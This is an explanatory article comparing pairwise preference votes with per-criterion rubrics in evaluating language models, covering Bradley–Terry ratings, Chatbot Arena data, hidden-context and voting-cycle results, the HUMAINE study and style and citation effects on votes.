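# Preference Rankings and Per-Criterion Rubrics: What Each Reveals About What an AI Evaluation Measures

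## What preference votes and rubrics record

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers to requests that have no answer key, such as a request for a legal memo or medical advice. Software can mark a multiple-choice test, but a person, or increasingly another language model, has to read and judge these answers.

Most evaluators collect those verdicts in one of two ways. In a pairwise preference, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. With a rubric, the judge checks one output at a time against a written list of criteria. People who build benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, rarely justify their choice between the two, according to *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a data set in which lawyers applied both methods to the same legal work. The choice matters because the two methods leave very different records, and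 anyone who later wants to know what a score means has only the record to work from.

### One question, two answers

In an invented example, two chatbots answer the question, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Is it safe to eat if I reheat it?"

Answer A is 250 words long. It correctly explains that bacteria in rice left at room temperature can produce a toxin that heat does not destroy, so reheating does not make the rice safe. Its advice to throw the rice away comes in the last paragraph. Answer B is 40 words long and opens with that advice, but wrongly adds that thorough reheating would make the rice safe. A is more accurate, but B is clearer and shorter.

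A preference vote for A over B is an ordinal signal. It shows that the judge ranked A higher, but not why, or by how much on any particular quality. A cook who knows about the toxin could have cast that vote, and so could a hurried reader who doesn't know about it and mistakes length for thoroughness.

Suppose a food-safety adviser writes a rubric with four criteria and gives each a weight, a number that determines how much that criterion counts in the total score.

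| | Correct on whether reheating helps (4 points) | Correct reason (2 points) | Advice in the first sentence (3 points) | Under 100 words (1 point) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | met | met | not met | not met | 6 |
| Answer B | not met | not met | met | met | 4 |

Each "met" or "not met" is a criterion verdict. Aggregation is the calculation that turns many verdicts into one score, and adding up the points is a simple way to do it. Evaluators also aggregate preference votes. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to turn thousands of votes like "A over B" into one strength score for each system, then rank the systems by score.

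A wins here by 6 to 4. With equal weights the answers would tie, and if the adviser raised the two presentation criteria to 4 points each, B would win by 8 to 6. So the result depends on the chosen weights, which the table lists. The voter who preferred A may have weighed accuracy against brevity in much the same way, but the vote doesn't record that weighing.

Real vote records contain more than "A over B", but little of the extra information concerns quality. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then votes for one, declares a tie, or selects "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1,799,991 of these comparisons. Each entry lists the two models, the vote, the time, a coded identifier for the voter, the language of the prompt,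 the lengths of the prompt and both answers, and tags for attributes such as code, mathematics and difficulty. The log does not include the prompts, the answers or the reasons for the votes. An analyst could therefore use it to test whether longer answers win more often, but not to check whether a particular answer deserved to win.

### Votes, overall ratings and criterion scores

People often confuse rubric scoring with direct assessment. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) separates three ways of using a language model as a judge: pairwise comparison; direct assessment, in which the judge rates one output on a numeric scale; and rubric-based evaluation, in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. A judge who uses direct assessment to rate Answer A at 6 out of 10 and Answer B at 4 produces the same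 two numbers as the food-safety rubric. Those ratings show how far apart the judge placed the answers, which a preference vote does not, but they don't record the reasons for the difference.

The way educators use the word "rubric" makes the confusion worse. In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), the education researcher James Popham described a rubric as a scoring guide with evaluative criteria, descriptions of the quality levels for each, and a scoring strategy. The strategy may be analytic, with a score for every criterion, or holistic, with one overall judgment that considers all the criteria together. Two examiners can therefore use the same criteria, but only the one scoring analytically will record a score for each.

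A rubric's total is also a single number. If an evaluator publishes "6 to 4" and discards the table of per-criterion scores, readers have only an overall rating. The methods differ in what the evaluator keeps besides that number.

### Where the methods came from

Both methods grew out of attempts to measure such things as handwriting and school essays, and they share an ancestor in the scale for English composition that Milo Hillegas built in 1912. *What Is Old Is New Again* (Grouling, 2022) recounts that Hillegas asked readers to arrange samples of writing from worst to best. The worst were near-gibberish that he had made up, and the best were passages from Jane Austen and the Brontës. Teachers then graded a pupil's essay by comparing it with the samples. The scale had levels, like a modern rubric, but they were derived from comparisons. A year later, the school administrator Franklin W.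 Johnson objected that the scale could not measure content or originality, and likened using it to weighing an object with a yardstick.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone based a theory of comparison on the fact that a judge's impression of the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often this variation reverses the verdict. The proportion of judgments in favour of one specimen therefore indicates the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law, the distance is 1.414 times *x*, where *x* is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion. If 70% of judgments favour Answer A over Answer B, *x* is about 0.52 and A is about 0.74 units above B, where one unit is the typical spread of impressions of a single answer. Thurstone thought this version good enough for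 rough work and named the Hillegas scale as an example.

He attached two conditions. The evaluator must first specify what the judges are to compare, such as weight, greyness or excellence. And when votes come from a group, the calculation is safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way" over particular elements of the specimen. Voters on the rice question could well split this way, with some caring about accuracy and others about brevity. The 70% would then reflect the relative size of the two camps, and the 0.74 units would describe a distance that few voters perceived.

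Supporters of comparison argue that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give the example that people's estimates of one object's weight vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. Examiners who use the method today work quickly and without a list of criteria. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, describe the judgments as relying on an internalised sense of better performance in the subject. Arena votes can test whether comparisons are steadier, because "both are bad" is an absolute verdict and "A is better" is a relative one. For pairs of models whose versions never changed, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023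 and August 2024, against an average share of 17.1%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The voters had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. Verdicts on a rubric criterion such as "clearly written" are also absolute and might well drift in the same way, though verdicts on a countable criterion such as "under 100 words" could not.

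Criterion-based marking developed as a way to reduce disagreement between markers. In the 1920s, education researchers introduced scales that scored separate elements of writing, but the modern form owes much to an experiment at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 student papers without common rules. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader. Most of the systematic differences in standards reflected five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good. This work led to a marking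 scheme with separate scores for ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording.

Both methods then moved into AI. Chatbot Arena opened to the public in spring 2023 and collected more than 240,000 votes within its first year (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By April 2025, it had more than three million (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Rubrics spread as researchers grew dissatisfied with overall verdicts, which, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), gave little insight into why a model succeeded or failed. Many AI rubrics are what the survey calls atomic, meaning that the judge answers yes or no to each criterion. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations. Legal experts wrote point-scoring criteria for BigLaw Bench, a set of tasks from commercial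 law practice.

### Why agreement is not enough

The construct is the quality an evaluator wants to measure. For the rice question, it might be how sound the food-safety advice is or how likely an ordinary reader is to act on it, and these could favour different answers. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Reliability is how consistent the results are across repeated judgments or different judges.

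Suppose that 95 of 100 judges prefer Answer A, which is also the more accurate answer, because long answers look careful. Their verdict is highly reliable, but it does not measure accuracy, since the same judges would choose the wrong answer just as confidently if it were longer. Rubrics have this problem too. Judges will agree on whether an answer has fewer than 100 words, but their agreement does not make word count evidence about safety. Popham observed that more detailed and constraining scoring rules generally increase agreement between raters. This happens whether or not the rules describe the quality being evaluated.

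Benchmark builders often don't show that a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article, but the shortfall in evidence is too large for that to matter much.

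A language-model judge can be reliable without being valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims and asked again. Some edits altered only style or layout, while others altered the correct verdict, for instance by stretching a finding about one case to cover all cases. Human annotators decided which edits altered the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The experiment covers one construct, but the paper also includes a general proof that a judge can combine any level of steadiness under the first kind of edit with any level of sensitivity to the second, so evidence about one places no limit on the other.

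Judges can also follow their instructions exactly and still give misleading results if the question doesn't match what the evaluator wants to measure. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, one of which had a wrong destination in its instructions. A judge model flagged every statement that contradicted the facts. When the agents could read each other's messages, the rate of flagged "hallucinations" rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which Rodrigues interpreted as an error spreading through the team. Three judge models from three companies then relabelled the saved outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it reported as someone else's claim. The new labels showed no measurable increase in asserted errors. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong destination,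 49 attributed it to another agent or source and none asserted it. The same three judges reproduced most of the original rise when Rodrigues counted any mention of a wrong value, so their agreement was about how often wrong values appeared. Rodrigues withdrew the claim about spreading errors, though human checks of the new labels are still pending.

Adding judges does not fix this. In a sample of 50 medical answers, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. The clinicians agreed only moderately, so the stricter one may not have been right, but adding similar models to the panel would not have shown which clinician was.

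### What an auditor asks

An audit examines what an evaluation measures rather than which system scored best. An auditor who receives the results of the rice comparison asks what quality the score tracks, why the winning output won, and who decided what counts.

A single vote doesn't show what quality the evaluation tracks. With enough votes, and the answers or at least their lengths, an analyst can look for features that winning answers share. A rubric shows from the start what the score was meant to measure. In this case, the adviser meant it to depend mostly on correctness about reheating. The auditor still has to check that the judge applied the criteria as written, and that good answers to such questions are the ones that meet them.

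Someone who has only the vote can reread the two texts, if anyone kept them, and guess why A won. Someone who has the rubric table can point to 6 points for accuracy against 4 for presentation, and can recompute the result under other weights. The table explains the total, but not why the judge marked a criterion as met. Yang and colleagues note that these verdicts are open to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece of work influences the verdicts on its separate criteria, so the table can conceal an overall judgment made beforehand.

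*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a broad concept, such as "a good answer", from the explicit definition that somebody narrows it down to, and both of these from the instrument that produces the numbers. The food-safety adviser decided what counts by writing a definition. On a voting site, each visitor narrows the concept privately, and the operator also decides who can vote and which models are compared. A vote log with coded identifiers shows that many people took part, but not whether any of them knew about food safety or what standard they applied.

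Wallach and colleagues argue that a written definition lets people other than engineers join the debate over what a measured concept means. In their example, a measure of text that demeans social groups, a colleague might notice that the list of language patterns omits common slurs. Someone who has already eaten the rice could make a similar objection to the adviser's rubric, which has no criterion for what to do next. That person could also have voted on the two answers, but the vote would not have recorded the objection.

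## How votes become one ranking and what the ranking loses

Chatbot Arena asks visitors only to pick the better of two answers, partly because its founders doubted that a large crowd of strangers could apply one rubric consistently (Chiang et al.). The site then has to turn millions of picks into one list of models. The usual method orders models well, but it reduces every vote to a win, a loss or a tie, and every model to a single number.

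### From votes to points

The calculation starts from a table of how often each model beat each of the others. Ranking the models by their overall share of wins would be unfair, since a model that had mostly met weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each model one strength and assuming that the strengths alone determine the chances in every match. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then:

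P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The natural logarithm of A's odds of winning therefore equals *a* − *b*. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so A's strength is about 0.41 higher than B's. Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A gap in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning, so one unit of strength equals about 174 points. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, and a 76% win rate to a lead of about 200.

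Arena at first computed its ratings much as chess federations do, adjusting them after every vote so that recent votes counted for more. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the whole history of votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Most models on the site never changed, so there was no reason for the order of the votes to matter.

Fitting means searching for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and these usually can't match every result exactly. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, each in 60 of 100 votes. Matching the first two results requires gaps of 0.41 each, but that would put A 0.81 ahead of C and predict that A wins 69% of their votes, not 60%, so no three strengths reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 0.27 above B and B 0.27 above C, which predicts 57% for A against B and for B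 against C, and 63% for A against C. This fit matches each model's total wins (120, 100 and 80) but none of the three win rates.

Arena shows closely matched models together more often, because it takes more votes to tell them apart. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that Arena would pick that pair, so that frequent pairings don't dominate the fit.

Arena publishes each model's rank with a "rank spread", the best and worst positions compatible with the confidence intervals. If a model's interval runs from 1,290 to 1,310 points, a rival with an interval of 1,315 to 1,330 is clearly ahead. Two other rivals with intervals of 1,300 to 1,320 may or may not be ahead, because their intervals overlap the model's. The model's rank spread is therefore 2 to 4.

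More votes narrow these intervals. With 10,000 votes split 60/40, the 70-point gap is accurate to within about 7 points. This precision applies only to how often A wins, and A could win that often for very different reasons.

### Three worlds with the same 60/40 record

The table describes three hypothetical cases in which model A is more accurate, model B has the better tone, and A wins 60% of the votes.

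| | Why A wins 60% | What repeated votes would look like | Which model to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split voters | 60% of voters care only about accuracy and 40% only about tone | Each voter always picks the same model | Depends on who the users are |
| Noisy voters | Every voter weighs both qualities and slightly favours A, but wavers | Each voter switches between models | A, by a small margin |
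| Mixed prompts | All voters agree, and A is better on 60% of prompts | The winner changes with the prompt, not the voter | Depends on the task |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives the same gap, 0.41 or 70 points, in all three worlds. In the world of split voters, a hospital choosing a chatbot to comfort anxious patients would be right to pick B if its patients resemble the 40%, but it can't learn that from the leaderboard. An auditor who has only the ranking can't find out which criteria mattered, or to whom.

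A larger set of models doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) constructed two populations of voters choosing among six models, *a* to *f*. In one, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The other population has ten equal groups with varied rankings, all of which put *f* fourth. Every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. In the population with ten groups, everyone who tries those three models will find their favourite among them, but in the polarised population, 40% of people will find only the three they like least.

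Haghtalab and colleagues also checked whether this could happen with realistic data. They simulated voters whose tastes clustered around Arena's 20 largest prompt categories, and counted a top-*k* list as unfair if more than 1/*k* of the voters preferred some excluded model to everything on the list. The Bradley–Terry ranking's top-four and top-five lists were unfair when voters within each cluster had very similar tastes. Only the top-five list was unfair when their tastes were somewhat less similar, and no list was unfair when their tastes were very diverse. Because the voters were simulated, the result shows that a ranking built from Arena's category rankings can shut out a sizeable group, but it doesn't show that the live leaderboard did.

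### How the fit treats hidden differences

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what the Bradley–Terry calculation does when it pools votes from people who want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as the voter's identity, the quality the voter had in mind, or a passing mood. They proved that, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, the calculation ranks the options by Borda count, which is each option's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from an old election rule that works the same way.

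Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the low-income minority, that information could determine whether they can afford college.

Votes don't record how much each person cares, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 of every 100 users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user, yet the answer that mentions it loses the vote by 80 to 20 and ends up 241 Elo points behind. If the 20 gained only 2 units each, mentioning the grant would do slight harm on average, but the votes and the Elo gap would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that,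 without information about how much each person cares, no procedure can always recover the order of the options by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

One reason to ignore intensity is that a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as the same paper points out. The fitted order also matches the order by average benefit when the hidden influences amount to random noise that affects every option alike. A leaderboard is most trustworthy under these conditions, which are roughly those of noisy voters, but an auditor can't tell from the ranking whether they hold.

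Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context. They trained a model to assign each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. They tested this on a public set of votes in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 for the two combined without labels. A drop like that suggests that something unrecorded affected the votes, though it doesn't identify what.

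Combining the two kinds of vote made standard scoring models worse at ranking safe answers above harmful ones. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, and the one trained on the combined votes did so for 25.1%.

### Voting cycles

Sometimes no single ranking fits the majority's wishes at all. Take three voters and three answers:

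- Ana prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A and A to B.

Three voters each rank three answers. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each voter is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the true rates are 67% and 33%. A leaderboard would look the same if voters couldn't tell the three answers apart.

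In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that one score per answer can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also showed that, in a standard model of how people's rankings vary, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with only three voters. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) respond by dropping the single score. For each type of prompt or user, they look for a mix of models that no other mix beats on average, and treat all the models in it as winners. In the example, the mix would contain A, B and C in equal parts.

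These results don't show that cycles are common on Arena. People's tastes are less random than in the standard model, and a leaderboard compares models averaged over thousands of prompts, not individual answers. The votes can help settle whether one score per model is good enough on Arena.

### Testing the one-score assumption on Arena

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using the public log of about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. If one score per model is enough, the results of A against B and of B against C determine how often A should beat C. This requirement is the two-option form of Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

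Choice theorists have long known that the axiom is likely to fail when two options are nearly alike. Listeners compare two recordings of the same piece of music on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. Language models also have near-copies, such as an updated version or a smaller model from the same generation. Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled every pair of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then estimated how much more lopsided the votes were for each kind of related pair than for unrelated pairs with the same gap in strength.

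| Relation | Multiplier on the log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1 would mean that the one-score rule held as well for relatives as for unrelated models. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The gap between them is about 105 Elo points based on the direct votes and about 73 based on the indirect ones.

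The figures in the table leave out ties. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena has done, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A newer and much smaller set of votes showed an effect in the same direction, with less certainty. The effect therefore looks real, but its size depends on how the analyst treats ties. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones (44% of votes between versions, against 35%).

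The order of the leaderboard is barely affected. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for relatedness moved no model by more than 8 Elo points. Scoring methods that allow for cycles predicted unseen votes only slightly better than plain Bradley–Terry, so cycles don't seem to be a serious problem at this level. The larger error is in the gap between related models, which a company looks at to judge whether its new version is better than the old one. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes between the two would typically give the win rate to within 3 percentage points. An estimate from votes against other opponents would stay about 2.5 points off, however many votes the company collected.

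The cause is unclear, and Arena's data isn't enough to distinguish between two possible explanations. Voters may compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Or they may disagree about qualities that near-copies share, and that disagreement would cancel out when two near-copies are compared.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues tested the full axiom by having four language-model judges choose from menus of three. Each menu included answers from one model and from an unrelated outsider. When the third answer came from a near-copy of the first model instead of another unrelated model, the odds of the outsider beating the first model rose by about 10%, because the near-copy took votes mainly from the model it resembled. But when the researchers compared choices within individual prompts, the average shift shrank to about 3%, and its interval included zero.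 Related models tended to do well and badly on the same prompts, so part of the axiom's apparent failure may come from averaging over prompts, as in the case of mixed prompts.

### HUMAINE: an overall vote with four more questions

The overall vote conceals a lot, so the obvious remedy is to ask voters more questions and record who they are. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did both in a project called HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, and they enlisted 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, all since superseded.

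Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. Every message went to both models, so that the two conversations could not drift apart because of what the participant asked. Afterwards, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on four criteria:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
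- trust, ethics and safety

A fifth question asked for the overall winner. The answers came to 119,890 judgments. These are still pairwise preferences, with no points and no written standard for what deserves a win, but each one is about a specified quality.

Petrova and colleagues recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups. They analysed the results with an extended Bradley–Terry model, which has a separate setting for how readily people declare ties on each question and lets each group's view of an AI model differ from the average. They then weighted the results to match census data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

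Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall question and in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. So in at least 55% of all comparisons, they chose an overall winner but declared a tie on safety. A high overall rank therefore usually doesn't mean that people found the model safer.

A safety tie can mean several things. Both models may have behaved equally well or equally badly. Safety may also never have come up, since almost 9% of the conversations were about sport, which seldom raises safety issues. In the 13% that were about health, both models could have made the same mistake without the participant noticing. The criterion also combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so a participant who found one model more open and the other more careful might have chosen a tie. The form offered only "A", "B" and "tie", so participants who couldn't tell had no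 way to say so. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models had become similarly safe or the quality was hard to judge in this setting, and they recommend conversations designed to bring up safety issues. Until such conversations are tested, the 65% is not evidence that the models were equally safe.

Age divided people more than anything else the researchers recorded. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, but chance should affect all three divisions to a similar degree and is unlikely to explain why age stands out. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among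 Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons in that older group.

Ranks also changed with the question:

| Model | Core task performance | Communication style | Fluidity | Trust, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2nd | 8th | 8th | not stated |
| Magistral Medium | 7th | not stated | 2nd | 12th |

xAI's Grok 3 ranked six places apart on reasoning and style. Ties were so common on trust, ethics and safety that Magistral Medium's twelfth place there depends largely on the minority of comparisons in which people saw a difference.

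Participants may not have judged the four criteria separately. Petrova and colleagues derived the criteria from a pilot in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 scales. The ratings were so closely correlated that the statistical model could not distinguish task effectiveness from reasoning, and the researchers concluded that people don't make many of the finer distinctions. An overall impression could have influenced each verdict, as in the halo effect, but it can't have determined them all, because the tie rates differed so much across criteria.

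### What a fuller record can restore

If HUMAINE had collected only the overall vote, its readers would have seen Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above 27 other models. They could not have known that most participants saw no difference in safety, or that Grok 3 did better on reasoning than on style. The researchers needed voters' ages to find the age differences, but they did not need the four extra questions.

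Different additions to the record help with different problems. Prompt categories can reveal mixed prompts, because an analyst can fit a separate ranking for each category. Coded voter identifiers help distinguish split voters from noisy ones if the same people vote often enough on similar comparisons. Demographic data can reveal a split only if it follows the recorded groups. If people who value accuracy and people who value tone are equally common at every age, rankings by age will look identical and won't show the split. Small groups are also difficult to analyze. In HUMAINE's British sample, one combination of ethnicity and party had only 26 observations.

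A model's score depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 100 people compare two models on safety, and 25 choose A, 10 choose B and 65 declare a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a 57.5% win rate and a lead of about 53 rating points. Dropping the ties gives it 71% and about 159 points. Neither figure shows that most people saw no difference, so an auditor needs the tie rate as well as the score. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) also found, in experiments with real and synthetic data, that a ranking needs more comparisons to settle when ties are frequent.

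None of these additions records a voter's reasons. HUMAINE's criteria come closest, but the form had no question about how much each one counted towards the overall choice. Where evaluators asked only for an overall winner, an analyst has to infer those reasons from features of the answers, such as length and formatting. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, has built a version of this into its ranking software, which can adjust the scores for style.

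## Finding out what preference votes reward

LMArena's style adjustment estimates the effects of answer length and model strength on votes at the same time. Counting how often the longer answer wins can't show whether voters reward length, because strong models may also write long answers.

### Adding features to the Bradley–Terry model

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which they introduced in August 2024. They gave the Bradley–Terry model an extra term for each measurable difference between the two answers. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes:

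ln(odds that A beats B) = *a* − *b* + *g* × *z*

As before, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. The new quantity *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the coefficient *g*, estimated from the votes, is how much that difference matters. Li and colleagues calculate *z* by dividing the difference in length by the combined length, because 20 extra words change a 20-word answer far more than a 500-word one. The rice answers had 250 and 40 words, so *z* is 210/290, or 0.72. If *g* were 0.5, length would add 0.36 to the log-odds, and A would win 59% of the votes against an equally strong model.

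The fit can separate the effect of length from that of strength because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B mainly when A's answer is longer, the estimate of *g* goes up, but if A wins just as often with short answers, the estimate of *a* goes up instead.

Li and colleagues adjusted the ranking for answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if all answers matched in length and formatting, but the unadjusted ranking is still the better guide to which answers they liked.

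### What votes show about citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models through a separate tab on the Arena site. They normalised the feature differences, so one unit is a step on the normalised scale rather than one word or one citation. The coefficient for length was 0.334. When an answer is one unit longer than its rival, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^0.334, or about 1.40, which turns an even match into a 58% win rate.

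| One unit more of | Coefficient | Win rate in an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, when the user wanted a simple fact | 0.156 | 54% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations of Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims and checked whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones, and contradicting citations had no clear effect. A win on Search Arena is therefore poor evidence that an answer's sources back it up. Still, the votes weren't random. Three experts who judged a sample of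 100 pairs agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite effect for the number of citations. Their main data set, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model lets the effect of each feature vary with the pair of models, the subject and the type of question. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations, relative to the rival answer, lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of the cited sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a second data set, with only 169 comparisons, people again preferred answers with fewer citations and more diverse sources.

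Several differences between the studies could explain the contradiction. The SciArena judges were researchers, who may be less swayed by the number of references. Both answers in a SciArena pair also drew on the same retrieved documents, whereas on Search Arena a model with more citations may have searched more widely. Hou and colleagues also held diversity constant. If an answer has more citations but no more diversity, many of the extra citations must repeat sources already cited rather than add new ones. The meaning of a "number of citations" coefficient therefore depends on which other variables are in the statistical model.

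What votes reward also depends on who judges. When Hou and colleagues gave the same SciArena pairs to four language models, the same increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 points when researchers voted. One of the models, Skywork, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points. Replacing human voters with a language model may therefore change what the votes reward, even if the ranking stays much the same.

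### Letting a language model propose the reasons

These regressions can only test features that somebody thought to measure. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o propose the features. They showed it both answers from each of 18,319 Arena comparisons, told it which had won, and asked for short phrases that could explain the choice. GPT-4o sorted the resulting 4,469 different phrases into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons.

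Clarity was the most common reason, at 48% of comparisons, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). A comparison could have several reasons. The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the phrases, but that doesn't mean they explain 89% of the votes.

A weakness of this method is that a language model could propose a plausible reason for either result, whatever the voter had in mind. It might propose "thoroughness" if told that the long rice answer won, or "conciseness" if told that the short one did. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the proposals with 50 people, who saw the answers and the winner and selected likely reasons from a list. The participants chose the generated reason more than 70% of the time. But they hadn't cast the original votes, so their agreement shows only that the reasons were plausible to onlookers.

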